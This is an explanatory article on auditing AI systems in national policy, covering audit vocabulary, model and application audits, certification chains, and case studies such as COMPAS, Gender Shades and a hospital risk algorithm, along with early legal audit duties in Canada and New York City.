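# Evaluation and audit of AI systems in national AI policy

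## What it means to audit an AI system, and why governments want it done

In an audit of an AI system, a qualified party systematically examines evidence to check whether claims about the system are accurate or whether it meets a standard. An audit can cover a program that screens job applicants, a large language model (a system that learns from huge amounts of text to produce more of it), or a company's procedures for deciding whether a model is safe to release. Companies audit their own systems, customers audit their suppliers, and independent firms, researchers and public bodies audit from outside. Governments write laws that require audits, buy AI themselves and supervise auditors, and since 2023 some have also tested models.

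Countries differ widely on how far to regulate AI, but they share the problem that test results often fail to predict how a system performs in use, because the scores are too high or because test conditions differ from real ones. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 post on the AI policy site of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, reports a growing consensus across jurisdictions that this gap needs closing. The post, which gives its authors' views and not the OECD's, counts eleven jurisdictions with a public institute or similar body that tests AI models.

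### The vocabulary

AI auditing took most of its terms from accounting and product safety, and people use them loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most capable models, distinguishes evaluation, verification and audit. Evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, such as testing a model on a set of questions. Verification is the narrower task of checking whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true, such as the amount of computing power a company reports for training a model. An audit usually includes both, and adds a qualified examiner, a systematic procedure and a conclusion that outsiders can rely on.

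ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the vocabulary that the two main international standards organisations maintain, defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that a product, service or organisation fulfils specified requirements. Testing, inspection and certification are all forms of it. Under this vocabulary, someone must define the requirements before an audit begins so that the auditor knows what information to collect, a condition that causes much trouble in AI.

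Assurance is the broadest term and includes auditing. In the British government's definition, as explained by the trade association techUK (2024), it means measuring how a system functions, evaluating its risks against benchmarks and standards, and communicating the findings. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) say an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and looks for failures. Assurance also examines how people built the system, continues throughout its life and helps them improve it. They note that others use "audit" for all of this.

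An audit may or may not end in a certificate, which is a written statement by a third party that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. Accreditation, which is easily confused with certification, is formal confirmation, usually by a national body, that a certifier, laboratory or inspector is competent and impartial. *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021), by RTAU, a British government unit for responsible technology, gives the example of the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), which accredits laboratories that test for asbestos.

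Audits also differ in who carries them out. The organisation itself makes a first-party assessment, a customer or other contracting party makes a second-party one, and an outsider with no stake in the result makes a third-party one. The ISO/IEC vocabulary separates these by who controls the assessment and what interest the assessor has in it, regardless of who employs the assessor. A consultant who performs a company's internal audit on its behalf and under its control is doing first-party work. Regulators that protect consumers can count as second parties, because they represent users. By this rule, an AI company that hires an outside laboratory and directs its tests has not obtained a third-party assessment.

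Internal checks are still useful. RTAU (2021) describes a division of labour in which a developer looks for bias through its own impact assessments and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and an external body then tests that work. Executives have a reason to do the internal checks properly if they expect an external one.

### Model, application, organisation

Early AI audits examined one application with one purpose. Large language models made that insufficient, because one company trains the model and many others build it into products that its maker may never see. For example, a hospital might want a triage tool that reads a patient's complaint on arrival at the emergency department and proposes how soon a clinician should see them. As is common, the tool might come from a small vendor and run on a language model that the vendor rents from a large AI company.

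*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes three layers of audit. One of these, the governance audit, examines the company that made the model. The auditor reviews the company's management and quality controls, assembles a dated record of the model's purpose, design choices, training data and tests, and establishes who is accountable for failures. The auditor needs privileged access to premises, documents and staff. The full report goes to the company's directors and usually stays confidential, though regulators and downstream developers may receive parts of it.

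A model audit examines the model itself, after its initial training and before its release. Mökander and colleagues suggest assessing at least four properties: performance, robustness against unexpected inputs, how hard it is to extract personal data from the model, and truthfulness. For truthfulness, an auditor might use TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions across 38 subject areas, scored as a percentage. Good general results need not carry over to a specialised field, so a high score would not establish that the model is truthful about chest pain, for example. The auditor needs roughly the same access to the model as its developer, including access to the training data.

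An application audit examines the triage tool in the setting where it is used. Auditors check whether the tool's purpose is lawful and permitted by the model's maker, and they measure how its outputs affect different groups of people, before and after the hospital starts using it. Access to inputs and outputs is generally enough. Some harms can be found only in this kind of audit, because what counts as unjust discrimination varies with context and jurisdiction. If the tool ranks older women with heart attacks too low, the evidence is in the hospital's own records.

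The layers depend on each other. The model audit produces a list of known limitations, and the application auditor checks whether the vendor took account of them. Logs from the hospital should go back to the model's maker, and the governance auditor checks that the maker has a way to use them. Mökander and colleagues would require every model provider to undergo governance and model audits, and would use application audits more selectively. They leave open who should carry out the audits.

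Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model underlying its product. But they put more weight on the organisation, because a model can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it, for instance when someone steals it or the company uses it internally. They surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that outside assessments focused on models and rarely covered safety culture or management.

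### The chain behind a certificate

The hospital cannot perform all these audits, and for most of what it buys it does not have to, because it relies on what trade officials call quality infrastructure. *Quality infrastructure*, from BIPM, the international bureau for weights and measures, gives the definition that the World Bank and the main international bodies in the field adopted in June 2017: the organisations, policies, laws and practices that support the quality, safety and environmental soundness of goods, services and processes. The parts of this infrastructure are metrology (the science of measurement), standardisation, accreditation, conformity assessment and, in regulated areas, market surveillance (official checks on products already on sale).

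The buyer relies on a standards body to write the criteria, an accreditation body to check the certifier, and the certifier to check the firm.

An audit starts with agreeing on what to measure. For a triage tool, experts must define a missed emergency, for example as a patient whom the tool ranked as non-urgent but who needed intensive care within a day. Until they agree, two vendors can both advertise 95 per cent accuracy and mean different things. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) cites a World Privacy Forum estimate that as many as 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

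A standards body then turns the measure into a requirement by setting the highest tolerable rate of missed emergencies, overall and for each age group, and the procedure for testing it. Without a standard, each certifier has to devise its own criteria, and a vendor can choose the most lenient certifier. This is close to the present state of AI. In September 2025 the UK government described technical standards for AI as still developing, which left it unclear what requirements either the systems or the people assuring them should meet.

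The certifier tests the tool, ideally on patient records that the vendor has never seen, and states in writing which version passed and under what conditions. Without a certifier, the hospital must either trust the vendor or run its own trial. A large teaching hospital might manage a trial, but a hundred smaller ones would repeat the same work or skip it.

An accreditation body checks that the certifier employs people who understand both statistics and emergency medicine, and that it does not stand to gain from a pass. Without accreditation, anyone can issue a certificate. Britain was in roughly this position in 2025. According to the UK government, certificates of competence in AI assurance existed, but their quality was hard to ascertain and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

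Accreditation for AI certifiers is still being developed. UKAS has run a pilot to accredit certifiers that work to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Schellman Compliance and TUV UK took part, and another 12 organisations were applying. But the standard covers only management systems, so a hospital can learn from a vendor's certificate that the vendor has orderly procedures, but not how many emergencies the vendor's tool misses.

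Surveillance after the sale means that an authority collects reports of failures and can order a product off the market. Without it, nobody may notice that a certificate issued in January no longer describes the tool after the AI company updates the language model in March. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, and propose that findings lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer hold.

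Health care is a favourable case for auditing AI because medical devices already go through testing and certification before launch. Mökander and colleagues suggest fitting application audits into those procedures. *What is AI assurance*, from BCS, the British professional body for computing, finds assurance most advanced in fields that already had safety regimes, namely finance, pharmaceuticals and the life sciences, and also well advanced for self-driving vehicles. A school that buys tutoring software has far fewer established procedures to rely on. Developing countries may have the same problem, since assurance tools are emerging largely in advanced economies. The resulting gaps are one of the main questions in *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem*, the 2026 work plan of Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose working group includes companies and civil society.

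### Buyers who cannot judge quality

techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* points out that most organisations buy AI instead of building it. Few of them can tell a good system from a poor one. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof showed how this kind of ignorance affects a market, using the example of second-hand cars, where Americans call the bad ones lemons. His argument also applies to triage tools, as a few invented figures can show.

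Suppose half the tools on offer are good and half are poor. A good tool is worth £100,000 to a hospital and costs its vendor £70,000 to build and support. A poor tool is worth £20,000 and costs £10,000. If hospitals could tell them apart, both kinds would sell, and every good tool would create £30,000 of benefit for buyer and seller to share. Hospitals cannot tell them apart. One that chooses blindly expects a value of

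½ × £100,000 + ½ × £20,000 = £60,000

and will pay no more than that. Vendors of good tools need £70,000, so they withdraw. Hospitals realise that only poor tools are left and cut their offers to £20,000. The careful vendors are gone, although hospitals would gladly have paid for their work.

Suppose an audit is always accurate and costs the vendor £15,000. A good vendor then spends £85,000 in total and can charge up to £100,000, so it returns to the market. If the audit cost more than £30,000, the vendor would stay out.

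Accuracy matters as well as price. Let the certifier pass all the good tools but also a share *p* of the poor ones, and let every vendor apply. The average certified tool is then worth

(£100,000 + £20,000 × *p*) ÷ (1 + *p*).

If the certifier passes half the poor tools, this comes to about £73,000. That is less than the £85,000 a good vendor has spent, so the good vendors leave again. They break even at *p* = 3/13, or about 23 per cent, and a certifier that passes a larger share of poor tools does not improve the market.

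Brundage and colleagues see the same mechanism among the leading AI companies, where responsible developers pay for safety work while less cautious ones spend less and make similar claims. They extend the argument to insurance, where an insurer that cannot tell careful companies from careless ones cannot price their risks. Some insurers have responded by excluding AI-related harm altogether.

The argument only partly justifies government action, because warranties, trial periods and reputation also protect buyers, and private certifiers can arise without any law. The argument also leaves out patients, who aren't involved in the sale. A hospital and a vendor may both be satisfied with a tool that works badly for a small group of patients.

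### What else governments hope to gain

Regulators have to protect those patients, and they need evidence to do it. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, built its 2024 report on AI accountability around this point. Its chapter on evaluation, NTIA's *AI System Evaluations* (2024), treats disclosure as valuable mainly when it leads to accountability, which requires critical evaluation of what is disclosed. An accuracy figure in a brochure is of little use to an enforcement agency until somebody can check it. Audits should therefore at least be able to validate a company's claims about a system's performance, its limitations and the controls around it. NTIA recommended that government require audits of high-risk systems wherever regulators have the authority.

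The organisations that answered NTIA's consultation were divided. Some were frustrated after decades of self-regulation in technology. Others doubted that independent audits were possible without agreed criteria, or expected audits to lead to rote checklists, industry capture and "audit-washing", the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent what a system does. NTIA took these concerns seriously but still recommended mandatory audits and public support for independent evaluators.

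In British documents, the most common reason for auditing AI systems is to encourage adoption. A hospital that does not trust triage tools will not buy them, and the UK government expects assurance to raise confidence, and confidence to raise investment and growth. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* also promises firmer evidence for policymakers, easier entry for new companies, and lower costs for companies that work across borders, though it gives no figures for the savings. Its five steps are to balance common tests with local languages and uses, test throughout a system's life, build up qualified examiners, fit the test to each company's place in the supply chain, and involve many parties in designing the tests.

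There is little evidence that audits increase adoption. BCS reports focus groups in which 35 members of the public stressed independent assessment and distrusted checks made only by profit-seeking developers. That is a reason to prefer third-party audits to first-party ones, but it does not show that the participants would use more AI if the audits took place. More trust is not always desirable, either. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), separates trust from trustworthiness, since people run risks when they trust a bad system and forgo benefits when they distrust a good one. On that view, a useful audit must sometimes lower confidence in a system.

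Assurance can also be an industry. CDEI took as its model cyber security, which employed 43,000 full-time workers in Britain in 2019, and argued that a country strong in legal and professional services could do well from AI assurance. The government has since valued the British AI assurance market at about £1 billion for 2024.

Governments also want AI systems audited for their own security. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic found that its model Mythos could detect severe vulnerabilities in all major web browsers and operating systems. A government has reason to know about such an ability regardless of whether the product is good value. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for the US government to test certain frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Brundage and colleagues add that audits could help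 in diplomacy. Rival governments are unlikely to open their laboratories to each other, but they might accept a neutral auditor who confirms that each side follows common rules, although no such arrangement exists yet for AI.

### Where the aims conflict

These purposes call for different audits. The hospital wants something cheap, public and comparable across vendors, and its certifier can usually assume that the vendor's documents are genuine. An auditor who must rule out deception cannot assume this, because the company might submit a better-behaved version of its model than the one it runs, or leave a training run off the list. To establish that the company has omitted nothing important, the auditor needs logs, interviews and long access to confidential material. Brundage and colleagues conclude that a single standard of audit would be either too weak for the most important cases or too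 burdensome for the rest. They instead propose four levels of assurance. Only the highest would rule out serious deception, and they consider the top two not yet feasible.

Problems arise when the public mistakes one kind of audit for the other. Financial auditors call this the expectations gap. People believe that a clean audit guarantees there was no fraud, but the auditor's mandate is more limited. They may likewise assume that a triage tool's certification guarantees more than the audit checked.

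Audits with different aims also call for different levels of secrecy. Buyers benefit from published results, but a government that learns how a model could help an attacker has good reason to withhold the details, so a hospital that runs the same model may never learn them.

Governments want an AI audit industry to grow, but they also want audits to be rigorous, and these aims can conflict. Demand for assurance has come largely from companies worried about their reputation. CDEI noted that such companies can commission only the checks that make them look good and skip the rest, which it called ethics washing. Stricter rules on who may audit would help, but they could also limit the number of auditors. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), a companion chapter of the American report, observes that the supply of capable evaluators already lags behind AI, and that requiring both high competence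 and strict independence could reduce it further and raise costs. Looser rules would produce more auditors but might lead to worse audits.

Governments could avoid part of this problem by doing the audits themselves. Brundage and colleagues advise against relying on that, because most states struggle to hire and keep the necessary experts and because it would concentrate power over AI in one institution. They prefer private auditors under public supervision, with government setting minimum requirements and punishing negligent work. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain business from this scheme, but their point about staffing is still hard to dismiss. NTIA reports a related shortage outside government. One large AI company told the agency that talent is concentrated in private AI laboratories, which leaves fewer people to evaluate them independently.

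## 2016–2020: outsiders test deployed systems and companies begin to audit themselves

Before governments hired anyone to evaluate AI, journalists and academics tested algorithms that courts, hospitals and software developers were already using. The testers had no legal powers and usually no help from the vendor. In about four years they developed much of the method that later auditors use and ran into most of its difficulties.

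### COMPAS and the choice of metric

COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. American judges and probation officers consult its score, which the vendor, Northpointe, calculates from a questionnaire that most defendants answer when they arrive in jail. In 2016 the non-profit newsroom ProPublica tested whether the scores were fair to black defendants, and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. A 2013 review of 19 tools for predicting reoffending had found that most had been validated in only one or two American studies, often by the tool's own developers.

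The reporters did not have Northpointe's formula, so they worked from its scores. They chose Broward County, Florida, because the state has strong open-records laws. The county gave them the scores of all 18,610 people it had assessed in 2013 and 2014, of whom 11,757 were awaiting trial. The reporters then matched names and birth dates against about 80,000 criminal records to see who had been arrested again within two years. When they checked 400 cases by hand, 3.75 per cent of the matches were wrong. Their main comparison covered 7,214 defendants with two full years of follow-up. They treated every score above "low" (5 or more out of 10) as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

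Among defendants whom COMPAS rated higher risk, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants reoffended, so the rating meant roughly the same for both groups. But its errors differed by race. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of black defendants higher risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants low risk. ProPublica concluded that the score was biased against black people.

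Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* rejected that conclusion, arguing that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for either race. Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel reanalysed the same data and also found no evidence of predictive bias by race.

Each side had done its sums correctly on its own measure. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why, with an identity that links four quantities. The base rate *p* is the share of a group that reoffends. The predictive value PPV is the share of higher-risk ratings that turn out right. The false-positive rate FPR is the share of non-reoffenders who get a higher-risk rating, and the miss rate FNR is the share of reoffenders who get a low one. Then

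FPR = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV × (1 − FNR).

The formula follows from counting people. The last factor, 1 − FNR, is the share of reoffenders whom the score rates as higher risk. Of all the people rated higher risk, a share PPV reoffend and a share 1 − PPV do not, so the middle factor is the number of people wrongly rated higher risk for each person rightly rated so. The first factor is the number of reoffenders per non-reoffender, and multiplying by it gives the share of non-reoffenders who are wrongly rated higher risk.

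In ProPublica's data the base rate was 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Putting its counts into the formula gives

black defendants: 1.059 × 0.588 × 0.720 ≈ 45 per cent

white defendants: 0.649 × 0.691 × 0.523 ≈ 23 per cent.

A hypothetical score could do better on Northpointe's measure, with higher-risk ratings that are right exactly 60 per cent of the time for both races, and catch 60 per cent of reoffenders in both. With the same base rates, its false-positive rate would still be 42 per cent for black defendants and 26 per cent for white ones. Another score could satisfy ProPublica, with a false-positive rate of 32 per cent and a miss rate of 37 per cent for both races. Its higher-risk ratings would then be right 67 per cent of the time for black defendants and only 56 per cent for white ones, so it would fail Northpointe's test. As long as the base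 rates differ, no imperfect score can pass both tests, so an auditor's choice of metric largely determines the finding.

Chouldechova judges the difference in error rates by how the court uses the score. Suppose a judge adds 100 days of detention for every higher-risk rating. Among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would then serve on average 21 days more than white defendants, because their false-positive rate is 21 percentage points higher. If a higher-risk rating instead led to help, such as drug treatment, the same gap would have a quite different effect.

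Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones. But when ProPublica counted only high scores, the false-positive rates were 16 per cent for black defendants and 5 per cent for white ones, a wider ratio than before. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* also relied on likelihood ratios, which compare how often reoffenders and non-reoffenders get a higher-risk rating. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white ones. ProPublica wrongly concluded that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black one. By its own figures, 59 per cent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 per cent of black defendants. The ratios do mean that a higher-risk rating is weaker evidence about a black defendant, but they have to differ when predictive values are similar and base rates are not.

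ProPublica published its data and calculations, so others could find its errors. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) identified a processing mistake that left too many reoffenders in the file. The two-year reoffending rate should have been 36.2 per cent, not 45.1. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values, on which Northpointe relied, but has little effect on the false-positive and miss rates.

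The ProPublica and Northpointe analyses share a more basic weakness because both measured crime by arrests. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same conduct, the base rates are distorted, and nobody could check this with the Broward County records.

### Gender Shades and the effect of naming companies

ProPublica was limited to cases the county had scored, but Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) could choose their own for *Gender Shades* because any software developer could use the systems they audited. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ each offered a service that classified the face in a photograph as "male" or "female". None of the three reported its accuracy on an existing public test in its documentation.

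The public tests would not have helped much anyway. One, a US government collection of 500 public figures, contained 22 darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own set from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries with many women in parliament and with populations at one end or the other of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist decided each person's skin type on a six-point medical scale, and the auditors split the scale in the middle into lighter and darker. Darker-skinned women made up about 21 per cent of the faces.

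They ran the test in April and May 2017. The services misclassified the following percentages of each group:

| Service | Everyone | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A buyer who saw only the first column might have thought any of these systems good enough to use. Splitting the results by sex alone or by skin type alone would have exposed some of the problem. But Face++ was nearly perfect on darker-skinned men, and an average over all darker faces would have hidden that.

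The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which could have explained the results. To test this, the auditors analysed South Africa separately, because its photographs were consistently good and its members of parliament had a wide range of skin types. The pattern held there, with Microsoft's system misclassifying 23.8 per cent of darker-skinned women but no men or lighter-skinned women.

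The auditors followed a practice from computer security, where a researcher who finds a flaw warns the vendor before telling the public. They sent the three companies the results in December 2017 and published the companies' names in February 2018. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

All three of the original companies had released new versions. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups fell from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall error also fell, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by making results worse for everyone else. Amazon misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5 per cent, while neither misclassified any lighter-skinned men.

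This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment would be for the effect of naming companies in public. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos, the companies not named, in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse start. Buolamwini was also assessing the effect of her own earlier audit. Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and three companies are unlikely to have made large corrections within seven months by chance.

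The companies corrected only a narrow problem, though. They knew how the auditors had built the test and, although they did not have the test set itself, could have tuned their products to similar faces. Telling men from women is also a different task from recognising a person. In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the American government's measurement agency, examined 189 face-recognition algorithms. When the algorithms checked whether two photographs showed the same person, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

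### How many cases an audit needs

Twenty-two darker-skinned women are too few for most purposes, and an auditor can calculate how many would be enough. Suppose a system makes errors on 10 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of another. The auditor wants at most a 5 per cent chance of reporting a gap when none exists (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting this one (the power). *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* gives the standard approximation. Add the two values from the normal distribution that correspond to these choices, 1.960 and 0.842, and square the sum. Multiply by the sum of the two groups' variances, and divide by the square of the gap. The variance of an error rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), so the number of cases in each group is

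(1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 683.

A slightly different formula in *Statistical primer* gives 686.

Small differences take many more cases to detect because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the gap. Distinguishing 10 per cent from 12.5 per cent takes about 2,500 cases per group, compared with only about 73 for 5 per cent and 20 per cent. *Gender Shades* had roughly 270 darker-skinned women, enough to detect the very large gaps it found but too few to detect a five-point gap reliably.

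The cases also have to be of the right kind. An auditor can use only true emergencies to test whether the triage tool from the previous section misses 15 per cent of emergencies among patients from an ethnic minority and 10 per cent among everyone else. If one arrival in 20 is an emergency and one patient in five belongs to the minority, the auditor needs the records of about 68,000 arrivals to find 683 minority emergencies. A small hospital might take years to see that many patients, and by then the vendor would probably have changed the tool.

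### Finding the cause as well as the disparity

ProPublica and the *Gender Shades* auditors could show that errors fell unevenly, but they could only guess at the reason. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that a large American teaching hospital used to decide which patients should get extra care, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. By industry estimates, American health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The researchers could investigate the reason for uneven errors because they had the program's inputs and scores, knew what its makers had trained it to predict, and had the patients' later medical records and bills.

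Their sample contained 6,079 black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients above the 97th percentile of risk for the programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Black patients at the 97th percentile were sicker than white patients with the same score, with an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions compared with 3.8. The researchers then simulated a fair cut-off by repeatedly replacing healthier white patients just above it with sicker black patients just below. This raised the black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

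The hospital wanted to find people with great medical needs, but the manufacturer had trained the program to predict what each patient would cost. For the same number of chronic conditions, black patients cost $1,801 less a year, probably because they had more trouble getting to care, trusted doctors less, or received different treatment. A program that predicted costs accurately was therefore bound to underestimate how ill black patients were, even though it did not use race.

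The program would have passed an audit against its own target, the cost of care, because black and white patients with the same score went on to cost nearly the same ($35,541 and $34,059 in the top 5 per cent of risk). Northpointe had defended COMPAS with this kind of test. The hospital's auditors could go further because they could compare the bills with a second measure, the patients' diagnoses and laboratory results. In Broward County, an arrest was the only sign of a crime, so there was no comparable second measure.

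The cause also suggested a remedy. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same hospital's data, changing only what the models predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up in the year. The patients the second model selected accounted for 12.1 per cent of all costs, compared with 16.5 per cent for the first, so it was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, though finding them was not the hospital's main aim.

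Doctors made many of the final decisions, but the researchers found that their judgement had corrected the bias only slightly. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3 per cent if the hospital had drawn names at random from patients with the same scores. Policymakers who rely on a "human in the loop" to catch biased scores should consider how small that difference is.

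This work required knowing the training target and having independent data on outcomes, both of which the customer could supply. It did not require access to the program's code. Disagreement over how much more an auditor should see intensified later, with large language models.

### An audit procedure for use inside a company

Someone at the manufacturer could have asked what the program predicted before any hospital bought it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) proposed a procedure for companies to ask such questions routinely. Most of the team worked at Google. It included Gebru, and Raji had co-written the follow-up to *Gender Shades*, so some of them had audited companies from outside and knew how little outsiders could see. Outsiders also tend to arrive after a system has done harm, whereas employees can examine training data and unfinished models,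 and can stop a launch.

The team took its tools from older industries. Makers of medical devices must keep a "design history file" that records each step of development. Aerospace engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, in which they list every way a design could fail and what would follow, then decide which failures to deal with first. To show how these tools would work for AI, Raji and colleagues described a fictional consulting company with five ethical principles, including privacy, safety and non-discrimination. Its two clients are a child-protection agency that wants software to screen for abuse and a photo-booth company that wants a camera that fires when the customer smiles.

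The audit begins with scoping, in which the product team hands over its requirements and confirms which principles apply. The auditors hardly examine the software at this point. They write an ethical review of the intended use, with help from outside experts and people the system might harm. They also write a social impact assessment of how severe the harm could be. For the photo booth, the worst outcome seems to be an annoyed customer, while a bad abuse-screening tool could lead to a child's death or break up a family.

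In the mapping stage, the auditors list the people involved and what each of them built, interview them about their decisions, and start the failure analysis. A false alarm from the screening tool could lead to a child being taken from parents who would have coped, and a missed case could leave a child in danger. How to weigh these harms against each other is a question of values, so the auditors should make the team state its choice openly instead of leaving it hidden in a technical setting. The photo booth could also cause harm, because it may fail people with autism or people from cultures where it is not customary to smile for photographs.

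Next the auditors collect documents and check them against a list. The list includes a datasheet for each dataset, describing how it was gathered and whom it represents, and a model card for each model, giving its intended use and its performance for different groups. In the photo-booth example, the datasheet shows that nearly 78 per cent of the faces in the training data belong to people aged 45 or younger. Teams often lack these documents, so the auditors may demand them after the fact or write them themselves.

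The auditors begin testing only after these steps, and they use the failure analysis to decide what to test. They give the smile detector faces chosen to cause errors, and try the screening tool on different kinds of families to see whether it has learned to associate abuse with race or poverty. They then rate each risk as high, medium or low by its likelihood and severity.

In the last stage, reflection, the auditors compare the results with the company's principles and agree on fixes with the engineers. The photo-booth project might go ahead once the company has added more varied faces to the training data and turned the smile trigger off by default. The abuse-screening project might stop altogether. The auditors keep the whole record in a design history file and summarise it in a report for management.

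A procedure like this could well have caught the cost target in the hospital program, since reviewers would have had to compare what the software predicted with what it was for. It is less useful for deciding when a system is fair enough. If the smile detector works better for some groups than for others, engineers need to know how small the gap has to be, and Raji and colleagues had no general answer. They hoped the field would develop thresholds like those safety engineers use.

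Outsiders have good reasons to doubt the result of an internal audit even when the auditors are honest. The auditors work for the company, measure it against principles it chose, and report mainly to its managers. If they also write the missing documentation, they assess some of their own work. The procedure starts only after somebody has decided to hold an audit, so a company can avoid auditing its most problematic product. Raji and colleagues acknowledge the conflict of interest and warn that an internal audit can turn into reputation management. They point out that in aviation and pharmaceuticals, internal audits are one part of a larger system of required checks.

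Internal and external figures had already differed widely in IBM's case. After the first *Gender Shades* audit, IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers in which its software was more than 99 per cent confident, and the outside auditors had counted them all. Either choice can be defended, but a customer who had only IBM's figure would not have known about the other.

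The two worked examples in the 2020 procedure are fictional, so they don't show how often a real company would cancel a profitable product on its own auditors' advice. The procedure also did not require a company to publish the report or act on it, and legislators were only starting to write such requirements.

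## 2019–2025: the first legal duties to assess and audit algorithms

In 2019, Canada's federal government became one of the first to impose such requirements when it told its departments to assess the systems they use for administrative decisions. New York City followed in 2021 with a law on hiring tools, and the European Union in 2022 with one on large online platforms. The results of each rule depended heavily on who decided whether it applied and on whether anyone checked compliance.

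### Canada: departments score their own systems

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* aims to keep automated decisions lawful, transparent and procedurally fair under ordinary administrative law. A department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results before it puts a system into service. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change.

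The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questions cover the system's design, its algorithm, the type of decision, the impact and the data. The answers carry different weights and add up to a score, which places the system at one of four levels, from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact).

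The level determines how much further scrutiny a system gets. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* explains that from level 2 upwards, the department must commission a peer review and find suitable reviewers. An early draft of another of its guides, *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, also tied approval to the level. Level 1 systems needed no approval, levels 2 and 3 needed the consent of a central review board for government technology, and level 4 also needed specific authority from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

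This is a first-party assessment because the department that wants the system answers the questions. An official who slightly understates the effects on people can keep a system at level 1 and avoid the peer review. The main safeguard is publication, which lets outsiders compare the answers with what the system does.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *DADM 3rd review Phase 1 consultation* proposed requiring departments to release assessments before a system goes live, which implies that in the Directive's first years they could publish them after launch. It also proposed that departments finish peer reviews before launch and publish a summary. The government amended the Directive after that review, and the current text requires a department to release its assessment before a system goes into production.

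Departments' compliance is hard to measure from outside. Each published assessment shows that a department assessed one system, but calculating a compliance rate also requires a list of the systems that needed an assessment. The quality of the answers seems to have varied too. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a web page for departments, lists a guide intended to make responses better and more consistent.

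### New York City: one ratio, once a year

New York City's Local Law 144 bars private employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, set out the bias calculation in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). According to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, New York became the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems when enforcement began in July 2023.

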